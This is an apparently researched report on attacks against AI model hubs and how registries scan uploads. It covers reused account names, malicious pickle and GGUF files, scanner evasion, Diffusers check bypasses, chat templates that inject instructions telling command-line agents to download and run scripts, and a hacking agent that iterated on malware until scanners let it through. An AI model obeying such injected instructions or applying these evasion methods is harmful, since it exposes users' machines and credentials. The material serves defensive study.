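Even a correctly spelt name can lead to the wrong publisher. Suppose the clinic's software downloads the 4-bit model by name whenever it starts on a new machine, and the volunteer who made the model closes their account. Hugging Face makes the account name available again. At first the clinic's software reports that the model does not exist. If an attacker then registers the name and uploads a model under the old title, the software downloads the attacker's files.

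Users get less warning when a company transfers its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the redirect keeps working even if the company later deletes the old account. But if an attacker then creates an account under the old name, that account overrides the redirect, and users begin to receive the attacker's model without any interruption.

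Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud registries. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy selected Hugging Face models directly, and showed a green tick beside those Google had verified would run on the service. The researchers found several of these models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server, and deployed it through Vertex AI. This let them into the container running the model, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

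On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave the researchers the permissions of the service that ran the model, and so initial access to a customer's Azure environment. They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle and thousands of GitHub repositories that referred to names an attacker could claim. They removed their code from the test models after each demonstration.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* confirms that Microsoft and Hugging Face were also told, but neither SecurityWeek nor Unit 42 reports a remedy from them. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

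Hugging Face had known about a version of the problem since 2023, when the security company Legit Security described it under the name AIJacking. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* reports that Hugging Face told Legit Security it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models after they were renamed. It had to retire less popular names by hand, and Legit Security's co-founder doubted that this could work on a large scale. Estimates of the danger differed in size and in what they counted. The Information wrote of hundreds of thousands of apps that relied on one publisher's models, while the headline of Legit Security's account was *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*.

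A hub could prevent most of this by never reissuing a name, or by waiting a long time before doing so. Microsoft has announced a waiting period for Azure Container Registry, its storage service for container images. Other customers cannot take a deleted registry's name until the period ends. This delay gives users time to notice that a model is gone, but it would do little for those whose requests are still being redirected.

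Users can protect themselves by requesting a particular commit as well as a name. A commit's identifier works like a digest, so the download fails if an attacker reuses the name for different files. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this and advise organisations to keep their own copy of any model they depend on. A signature check would also catch the switch if the expected identity comes from outside the hub. But if the hub signs uploads in the name of the account, as in Kaggle's prototype, the new owner of an old name might be able to sign under it.

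### The false Privacy Filter

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a successful attack in May 2026 that did not involve taking over anyone's name. OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter, and an account named Open-OSS published what looked like the same model on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified the repository as malicious on 7 May, when it was among the most prominent on the site.

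The attacker had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary program for loading a model. It then called a function, misleadingly named as if it verified a checksum, that turned off the security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window.

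Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attacker could change it without touching the files on Hugging Face. It failed silently on systems other than Windows. On Windows it downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the next file. That file was a program that stole browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker's server. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

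The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fit neither pattern.

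Some of the same accounts followed another user, anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with almost the same malicious script. Several were named as if they were quantised or merged copies of well-known models, the kind of file the clinic was looking for. Hugging Face removed the false Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

A spelling check would probably have missed this case, which HiddenLayer calls typosquatting, because "Open-OSS" is four edits away from "OpenAI" and the model's name was correct. Users who followed the link on OpenAI's website would have reached the right account, but those who searched the hub and trusted the rankings could easily have picked the false one.

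### What popularity counts are worth

The download figure is the easiest to misread. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers, but a download counter records requests for files, and one computer can make many. The 244,000 downloads over 18 hours average fewer than four per second, which a single script could manage. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people ran the malware, and the number could be a tiny fraction of the downloads.

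Likes are a little harder to fake because each one needs an account, but whoever faked these apparently had little trouble getting 667 accounts. The trending list then made the problem worse, because such lists favor recent activity. A burst of fake activity can put a repository in front of real users, whose visits and downloads add to the count.

A popularity count, such as downloads, is useful to a buyer only if dishonest publishers find it harder to raise than honest ones do. Even genuine popularity can be weak evidence of quality. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found that the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face in 2023, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card, the page where publishers describe a model and its limits.

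The best measurements of false popularity come from GitHub, where users give a project a star to show approval or to save it for later. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which each project received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

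The search found about six million suspected fake stars. The researchers then identified 18,617 projects that had probably bought stars, meaning those with a sudden burst of suspected fakes that also made up a substantial share of their total. At the peak, in July 2024, these projects were 16.66% of all projects that received 50 or more stars that month.

Nobody can check directly whether a star is fake, so He and colleagues tested their method in two indirect ways. They ran it on a known malware campaign, where it detected 81% of the projects. They also found that 90% of the projects they suspected had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that most of the suspected projects were illegitimate, but it doesn't prove that any one project bought its stars. Fake accounts also star legitimate, popular projects, probably to look more natural.

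Fake stars seem to have had a limited effect. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects appeared in records of GitHub's trending page, although those records covered just five programming languages. Bought stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. That is still enough time to spread malware. The false Privacy Filter reached the top of Hugging Face's list in less than a day.

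There seems to be no study of this size for model hubs, but the GitHub results suggest better things to check than stars. The fake accounts rarely reported bugs, proposed changes or wrote comments, and about 70% of the software packages linked to suspect projects had no other package that depended on them. The clinic would learn more from a few detailed bug reports, with replies from the quantiser, than from several hundred likes.

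### Why reputation matters when quality is hidden

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) analyzes a similar market, for used cars, in which sellers know the cars' faults and buyers do not. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $2,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $1,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $1,500. If owners of good cars want at least $1,800, they keep them, and only bad cars remain for sale. Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can counter the problem, because they give the seller something to lose.

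Most models on a hub are free to download, but publishing them carefully still costs money. If users cannot see the difference, a quantiser who spends two days testing a file gets no more downloads than one who tests nothing. A reputation that follows the publisher from one release to the next can reward the extra work.

Two later papers explain why this is difficult online. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one person can pose as many people, except under conditions that rarely hold in practice. The 667 likes look like an attack of this kind. Hugging Face is a central authority, but it doesn't establish who is behind ordinary accounts.

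*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, studies people who can drop a bad name and start again with a new one. If a new name is free and newcomers receive full trust, cheating has no lasting consequences for the cheater. A community can protect itself by distrusting newcomers until they have behaved well for some time, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. The paper also considers entry fees and names that each person can obtain only once. On a model hub, distrust of newcomers would fall hardest on volunteers like the clinic's quantiser. It would not stop a patient attacker who uploads harmless files first and makes them malicious later.

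### When honesty pays

A standard result from the theory of repeated games shows how strong a reputation has to be. Suppose a publisher earns a profit of v in each period as long as users trust it. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is what one unit of profit in the next period is worth today. By betraying users once, for example by selling access to their machines, the publisher gains an extra g. With probability p, users detect the betrayal and trace it to the publisher, who then loses all later profits. Those profits are worth

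dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

Honesty pays as long as the gain from betrayal is no larger than the expected loss:

g ≤ p × dv/(1 − d)

If v = 1,000 and d = 0.99, the future profits are worth 990/0.01 = 99,000. When the chance of getting caught, p, is 0.9, reputation can deter any betrayal that brings in up to 89,100. When p is 0.05, the limit falls to 4,950, even though the publisher and its business are the same.

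The formula assumes that a publisher that gets caught never earns anything again. If it can return under a new name and win back full trust after 12 periods, it loses only those 12 periods of profit, worth about 11,250, and the limit is about 10,100 even with p at 0.9. A publisher that plans to leave the business soon has a low d, because it expects few future profits. With d at 0.5 and p at 0.9, the limit is 900.

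The account behind the false Privacy Filter had no honest business to lose, so its v was close to zero. HiddenLayer caught it quickly, but even with a high p, the product of p and v was still close to zero. Someone who registers another publisher's old name or steals its password also has little to lose, because they benefit from a reputation somebody else built and any loss falls on the original owner. A forfeitable deposit could give a new account something to lose.

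For an established publisher, reputation should be a good deterrent against faults that users notice soon and can trace, such as malicious loading code, files that do not run, or a 4-bit copy that performs far worse than described. It also discourages carelessness, in which case g is the money saved by skipping a test. It can't deter a fault the publisher doesn't know about, such as poisoned text in a dataset it collected, but it gives the publisher a reason to look for such faults.

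Reputation is much weaker against hidden faults. There might be a 20% chance that anyone notices the backdoor that drops allergies from some of the clinic's notes. If someone does, there might be a 25% chance of tracing it to the right party, since the fault could lie with the base model, the 4-bit copy, the adapter or the combination. Multiplying the two gives a p of 0.05, the lower figure in the example above. Signatures would show who released each file, but someone would still have to test the parts separately to find which one caused the omission. Even if tracing always succeeded, p would rise only to 0.2 and the limit to 19,800, because the backdoor would still go unnoticed 80% of the time.

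## How model hubs and cloud registries scan uploads

A new account has no reputation to judge, but a hub can still examine the files the account uploads. Hugging Face has done so since 2021. Its scanners, and those of the security companies it works with, look mainly for code that would run on a user's computer when they load a model. The scans help answer the clinic's fourth question, whether the files are safe to load, but provide very little information about the fifth, how the model will behave.

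### How loading a model can run code

A pickle file can call functions while it loads because it is a program for a small virtual machine inside Python, as Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025). The machine runs the file's instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions build simple things such as numbers and lists, but one imports a Python function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the stack. The object on top of the stack at the end is the loaded model.

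Pickle has these instructions because a list of values is not enough to rebuild some objects. A programmer can specify a function that restores such an object, for example by reading weights from a second file. Pickle saves the function's name and arguments, and calls the function when somebody loads the pickle file. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating system commands. The commands run during loading, and the model may then work normally. Security researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011.

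Custom Python files are a more open way to run code. The configuration file specifies where they are, and Hugging Face's library should run them only if the user has turned on the trust_remote_code setting.

Chat templates normally run in a restricted environment, so a malicious one does its damage through the text it adds to the conversation. In an ordinary chat, that text might lead the model to recommend a dangerous command to the user. If the model controls an agent, meaning software that can run the model's commands, the text can cause the agent to run the dangerous command itself.

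### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. Kellas and colleagues consider it secure because it holds only weights and no executable code, and they cite independent audits. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file unless its tensors (blocks of numbers, such as a weight matrix) fill it exactly. An attacker therefore can't attach a program to the end of the file.

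These protections cover only the weights file. The same folder can still hold custom Python code, a malicious chat template or a pickle file, and the weights themselves may contain a backdoor. Kellas and colleagues found that some people who adapted recent models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 released the result with an extra pickle file of training settings. The researcher who trained the clinic's adapter could easily have done the same, even if its weights were in safetensors.

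Pickle also remains common for weights. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model. Users downloaded pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available in no other format. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software, so a user can still load the riskier file by accident.

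### What a scanner does with an upload

Scanners differ in detail, but a typical one goes through these steps:

1. It unpacks the upload. A PyTorch model file is usually an archive with the pickle program inside it.
2. It reads the pickle instructions without carrying them out, and lists every function they would import.
3. It compares this list with functions its makers consider dangerous (a deny list) or safe (an allow list).
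4. It searches the files for patterns from known malware, as ordinary antivirus software does.
5. It reports a result, and the hub shows a warning or blocks the file.

Hugging Face checks the imports with its own tool, picklescan, and checks for known malware with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. It has also sent files to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs on the same file. HiddenLayer examined repositories after the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and found that the hub had submitted every file in them to VirusTotal.

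Users can see the list of imports on a model's page, but they may not know whether those imports are safe. Kellas and colleagues describe a model that finds names in English text, which was built with a library called flair and has been downloaded over a million times. Hugging Face's scanner flagged some of its imports as suspicious. The researchers had to review the file's operations by hand and then read flair's source code to determine that the model was harmless. Hardly any of its users could have done the same, so most would have had to ignore the warning or give up a harmless model.

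### How often scanners are wrong

Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners and two safer loaders on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones. Some of the malicious models came from real attacks, and researchers made the rest for testing. A safer loader blocks instructions that its rules do not allow, rather than labeling the file as safe or malicious, so the table counts a block as a detection.

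| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Deny list, without running the file | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Deny list, while the file loads | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Fixed allow list | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Separate allow list for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

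One sentence in the paper says that ModelScan raised no false alarms, but its results table and another sentence both give 16.

Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its deny list. Three loaded further instructions from outside the file at run time, so a scanner that reads only the file could not inspect them. ModelScan missed the last one because it stopped reading the file too early. Its developers can fix the early stop and add the five functions to the list, but Python has a huge number of functions and anyone can publish more, so a deny list will always be incomplete.

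ModelTracer loads the model and monitors its behavior, which should defeat most attempts to disguise a function. It missed almost half the malicious models because it raised an alarm for only four kinds of system activity, such as opening a network connection. Reading and writing files were not among them, so a program could read the clinic's patient records without raising an alarm.

The false-alarm rate may matter more to a hub than the miss rate. Suppose a hub has a million pickle models and 100 of them are malicious. At ModelScan's rates, it would catch about 89 malicious models and also flag about 63,500 harmless ones, so only one warning in about 700 would be correct. The real proportion could be higher or lower, because the test used popular models from 16 libraries rather than a random sample. But as long as malicious models are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner will produce mostly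 false alarms. Blocking every flagged file would anger thousands of honest publishers, which helps explain why hubs prefer to show warnings.

Real attackers can also run a freely available scanner on their own file and change it until the warning disappears, which the test did not allow. Kellas and colleagues made two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, one by using functions missing from the scanners' lists and the other by calling listed functions indirectly. They also cite PickleCloak, a tool that automatically searches for suitable functions.

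### Loaders that refuse unknown functions

PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since PyTorch 2.6, instead permits only a short list of functions. It stopped every malicious model in the test because none could do harm with those functions alone.

The loader accepted every harmless model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four, which include flair and two versions of YOLO, a popular system for recognising objects in images. In a larger sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would refuse. Users can add functions to its list, but must decide alone which ones are safe. Some library developers avoid complaints by turning the loader off. Flair does this so that its own models will load, which leaves only the scanners to protect its users.

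PickleBall is designed to keep the safety of an allow list while refusing fewer good models. It builds the list by reading the source code of the library that made the model and working out which classes and functions a genuine model from that library would need. During loading, it replaces anything outside the list with an inactive placeholder, and stops the program only if the model later tries to use the placeholder. This allows many harmless models to load even though they contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run them.

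PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader refused, but it also refused two that PyTorch's loader accepted. Most of its failures came from YOLO, where it loaded only 19 of 63 models, mainly because the files referred to functions by inconsistent names. Without the YOLO models, it loaded 182 of 189, or 96%. The overall refusal rate of 20.2% therefore depends heavily on how many YOLO models the researchers included. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to prepare the list for a library, and enforcing it added 1.75% to the median loading time.

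An attacker might still be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack in 2025, but they did not rule it out. The method also assumes that the library is not malicious, since a malicious library would produce an allow list that permits harmful functions.

### The Diffusers flaws

A safe rule does not help if the software applies it to one set of files and then loads another. This happened in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound. The Hacker News reports 8.1 million downloads of the library in July 2026.

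Diffusers used to fetch a model in two requests. In the first, it downloaded the configuration file and checked it for references to custom code. If it found any and the user had not turned on trust_remote_code, it stopped. Otherwise, it downloaded the rest of the model in the second request and could then load code from it without checking again.

Researchers at Zafran, a security company, found several ways to exploit this design. The public record groups them into three vulnerabilities, with severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes one in which the check and the loader determined the code file's name differently, so the loader could run a file that had not been checked. Another includes a case where the library skipped the check when the model was already on the user's disk.

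The remaining flaw was that the library requested the configuration twice. If the publisher changed it between the two requests, the library would check the old version and load the new one. Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a user's first download of the model. An attacker would need luck to hit one chosen victim, but would have better odds of hitting some user of a popular model. If 100,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, about 1.16 downloads would start every second, and an average of 0.35 would be inside the gap at any moment. Zafran noted that an attacker could change the configuration briefly and then restore it, which would leave little for a later visitor to notice.

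Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face fixed them in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May, and Zafran published its analysis on 27 July. The new version runs the check when the library loads the code, so there can no longer be a mismatch between the two. Hugging Face's security team has also acknowledged a similar flaw that Zafran reported in transformers, the company's main library for language models. Neither article mentions an attack that used any of these flaws.

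Specifying a fixed commit would have protected users from the timing attack, because both requests would have fetched the same version, but not from a repository that was malicious from the start. The developers recommended that users who could not update at once look for unexpected Python files themselves before loading a model.

### Programs hidden in GGUF files

The clinic's 4-bit model is probably in GGUF, the common format for quantised copies. Loading a GGUF file is not known to run code, and it contains nothing for a pickle scanner to examine. But in November 2026 Düzgün described attacks that used GGUF files.

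Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them contained GGUF files. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious models from two accounts. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total.

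An account called Mir2k had published two of the five. A GGUF file begins with a description of where each tensor is stored, and the programs that run these models ignore anything after the last tensor. Mir2k had attached a Windows program there that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and let the attacker control the computer. In one of the two files, Mir2k had also compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. ThreatRoundup says that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the files.

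The hidden program could not start on its own. ThreatRoundup reports that Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November and uploaded the two models with clean chat templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command, which would unpack and start the hidden program if a user copied and ran it. Anyone who had downloaded a model before the change had the program on their disk but not the template that produced the command.

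黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes the files as completely clean at first, but according to Düzgün, only the templates were clean. A scan at upload could have found the extra bytes by comparing the length of the file with the end of the last tensor. That scan would have missed the hostile template, which was added later, so a hub also has to scan every change after upload.

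Pinning the commit would have partly protected the clinic. In GGUF the template is part of the model file, so changing the template changes the file's digest. If the clinic had accepted only a file that matched the digest it first recorded, it would have kept the clean template, but also the hidden program. A signature would not have helped, because Mir2k could have signed both versions.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical models with no hidden program. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template inserted a false system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover everything the script would have installed. The models would have posed no danger to users who only chatted with them, but users who let an agent run commands without approval might never have seen the instruction.

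### What the number five means

Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, or one in 45,000 among repositories with GGUF files. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common dangerous models are on Hugging Face. The published results concern hostile templates and bytes hidden in GGUF files, and a search for these would miss malicious pickle files, custom Python code and backdoors in the weights.

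Earlier searches for other kinds of malicious file found many more. OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024), which summarises a Forbes article, reports that Protect AI found over 3,000 malicious files in its first months of scanning the site. One model, falsely presented as coming from the genetic testing company 23andMe, searched users' machines for passwords to Amazon's cloud service and was downloaded thousands of times before anyone spotted it. The two counts measure different things, so comparing them can't establish whether the hub became safer between 2024 and 2026.

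Düzgün's scan also covered only a single day, so it could not include models that Hugging Face had already removed or attacks that began later. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign set up on 29 and 30 November, which used 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face and at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. The pages sent visitors through GitHub to another website that hosted the malware. No scan of model files would have found it, because the model repositories did not need to contain any harmful files. The fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found in May also used malware hosted elsewhere.

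The number of people affected is just as uncertain. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the title but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A victim also had to run the printed command or use an agent with access to the command line, so infections were probably far fewer than downloads. However, the download count kept rising after the scan and reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃's article.

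### An AI agent uploads malware

Two days before Düzgün's scan, Hugging Face removed a different set of malicious repositories. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes in detail the report by JFrog, a software security company that investigated them. On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a small fine-tuned Llama model, but its files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys.

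This repository used all three routes into a user's machine. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python code, two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template was written to escape its sandbox. Current software blocks the last two by default. PyTorch's weights-only loader rejects the pickle files, and transformers keeps the template in its sandbox. The custom code would still run for anyone who turned on trust_remote_code, and some servers process chat templates without a sandbox.

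The program sent whatever it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, so a company that allows its servers to contact the hub would have seen traffic to a familiar site. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine used to create it and published that machine's secrets. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the attacker was using ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

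Over the next few hours the agent created nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after the first model, it published another under a new account name, with a configuration and code but no weights. The pickle scanner had no pickle file to read, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A person could have made the same change, but an agent can keep trying variations with little effort until one passes.

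Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found no data in the places where the program should have sent what it stole, so it saw no sign of a victim other than the attacker. The fast removal probably helped, but the account was also new and had no followers.

This upload should have been easy to flag because it had no weights. A scanner that checked for complete, working models would have flagged it, but would have missed a copy of a real model with one malicious Python file added. The better rule for the clinic is therefore to leave trust_remote_code off unless someone has read the code.

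### What different registries check

Hubs and cloud registries promise different things about their models. A hub where anyone can publish has to handle uploads from strangers, while a company that chooses its own catalogue can refuse a model before any customer sees it.

| Registry | Where its models come from | Known checks | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone with an account | Antivirus, pickle imports and Protect AI's scanner | A warning; staff may later disable the repository |
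| Kaggle | Its users | A prototype that signed uploads and checked the signatures | The hub displayed the result |
| NVIDIA NGC | NVIDIA releases them | A signature made just before release | Users find out only if they check the signature |
| Google Vertex AI | Google selects them from Hugging Face | Whether the model runs and whether its author's account still exists | Google blocks models whose authors have gone |

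Of the checks in this table, only Hugging Face's look for malicious code. Whatever scanning Google and Microsoft did in 2025 did not stop Unit 42 from deploying test models with its own code on both companies' services.

OODA Loop reports that Hugging Face shows the results of Protect AI's scanner before users download anything. This works for people who visit the model's page, but a warning there will not stop a program that downloads the model by name without opening the page. The clinic would need its own rule, such as refusing all pickle files and any file the hub has flagged.

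These checks also assess little of a model's output. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety training removed. Hugging Face took down one model advertised for cyberattacks, but many similar ones remained in November. Such a model can pass every scan for malicious code because it contains none. People have legitimate uses for models that refuse less, so a hub needs a policy and some way of testing behaviour, not just a search for a forbidden pattern.

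Removing a file from one registry does not remove it from the others. The account timdedid had also published its malicious model in the catalogue of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that copy still available on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. The page showed 173 downloads.

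KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, by requesting Ollama's manifest and finding that the SHA-256 digest of the model file matched the one in Düzgün's analysis. Ollama could have made the same comparison as soon as Düzgün published the digest. The comparison worked because timdedid had not altered the file, but an attacker could defeat it by changing one byte.

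## Written records of a model's data and ancestry

A matching digest can link two copies of a file, as it did with timdedid's model on Ollama, but it doesn't show how the first copy was made. The clinic needs a written record to find out which base model and data went into its adapter. The publisher usually writes that record, and an outsider can verify only parts of it.

### The main kinds of record

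The most familiar written record is the model card, in which a publisher describes a model's training, intended uses and limits in ordinary language. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found a card for 67% of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. The median card was 238 words long.

At the top of the card, the publisher can fill in a few fields for software to read. The base-model tag names the model's parent and can also show whether the new model is a fine-tune (a copy with further training), an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge of several models. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees, including one of an IBM Granite model and its 146 descendants. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for testing ancestry, points out that the tag is optional and nobody verifies it.

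An AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, puts similar information into a stricter format so that a program can search thousands of records at once. If researchers found poisoned text in a dataset, for example, a company could search for every model it uses that was trained on that dataset. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as ways to list the components of ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few organisations use AI-BOMs, partly because the tools are immature and the formats are sometimes incompatible. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) also says that few tools produce AI-BOMs automatically.

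SLSA build provenance, the kind of build attestation described earlier, would cover a single training run for a model. SLSA has three build levels. The first requires only that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record. The third also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the code it is running.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes linking such records into a chain. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. It is not a standard, and its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026. A company following the draft would hash every training document, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree and sign the value at the top. It would then sign a record for the weights, any quantised copy, each deployment and each answer the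 model gives. Each record would include the hash of the one before, so changing a record would break its link to the next. The draft has no format for fine-tuning or adapters, so the clinic's adapter would not fit into the chain.

### A record for the clinic's adapter

The researcher who trained the clinic's adapter might publish a record like this one, whose entries are invented:

| Field | Entry | Could a stranger check it? |
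|---|---|---|
| Adapter file | SHA-256 digest | Yes, by hashing the file |
| Rank | 16 | Yes, from the shapes of the matrices in the file |
| Base model | Name and digest of the 16-bit weights | In part: anyone can find those weights, but the researcher's use of them is the researcher's word |
| Training data | 12,000 anonymised notes from one hospital | No, because the notes are private |
| Training settings | Three passes through the data | No |
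| Licence | Apache-2.0 | In part: anyone can compare it with the base model's licence, but not confirm the right to use the notes |
| Test result | Kept 97% of allergies in 500 notes | Only if the researcher publishes the test notes |
| Known limits | English only; untested on 4-bit weights | In part, by trying other languages |
| Signature | The researcher's university account | Yes |

The fields a stranger can check mostly describe the finished file. The clinic would probably care most about the training data and the test result, but it has only the researcher's word for those.

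### What a signature on a record proves

The researcher can sign this record with the same tools used to sign the adapter. As with the quantiser's attestation, the signature would prove who made the statements, not that they are true. It would still be valid if the researcher had copied the notes from a website and described them as hospital records.

Sharif's sample record for training data has the same weakness. One field, "all_licensed", is set to "true", and another lists zero documents flagged in a search for poisoned text. Both are the company's own statements. The Merkle tree provides somewhat better evidence, because the company can prove that a particular document was on its list without revealing the rest. But the tree does not prove that the company trained on every document on the list, or only on those documents.

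Sharif's record for quantised models is easier to test. It contains the digests of the original and quantised files and the largest rounding error in each layer, so anyone with both files can recompute the errors. The clinic could do this for its 4-bit model if the base publisher had released the 16-bit weights.

Signing a record has some value even when nobody can check its contents. The publisher cannot quietly rewrite the record after a problem appears, and cannot easily deny having made a false statement in it. These constraints matter most to publishers with a reputation to lose.

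### How much of the record is filled in

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected data on 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran an OWASP tool on each model that reads its page and files and writes an AI-BOM in CycloneDX format. The study therefore measures how much a program can extract from public pages. It does not show how many publishers issue their own AI-BOMs, and that number is probably far smaller.

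The tool scores each AI-BOM out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories and awards points in each:

points = (fields present ÷ total fields) × weight

The tool gives a weight of 30 to model-card information, 20 each to required fields, metadata and basic facts about the model, and 10 to external links. It then deducts up to about 25% if important fields are missing. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, with an average of 54.3.

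These scores are more generous than they look. Every AI-BOM received the full 20 points for required fields, such as the name and version of the format, which the tool fills in itself. Nearly every one also received 8 points for metadata. About half of the average score would therefore go to a model whose page said almost nothing. The individual fields are more informative:

| Information | Share of the 97,940 AI-BOMs |
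|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The lowest figures may be due more to the tool than to what publishers left out. Hugging Face's model card template has a section on uses, and it seems unlikely that all the publishers of nearly 98,000 models left it blank. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

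A high score is also weak evidence that a publisher knows the model well. Many of the 269 models that shared the top score were quantised or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. The publishers of these copies may have taken a good card from the original.

Even tracing a model's ancestors often fails to reveal its training data. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the Hugging Face models that had at least one like in August 2025, along with their ancestors. They could link only 39,942 of these 152,246 models (26%) to a dataset on the site, even when they counted datasets listed for a model's ancestors.

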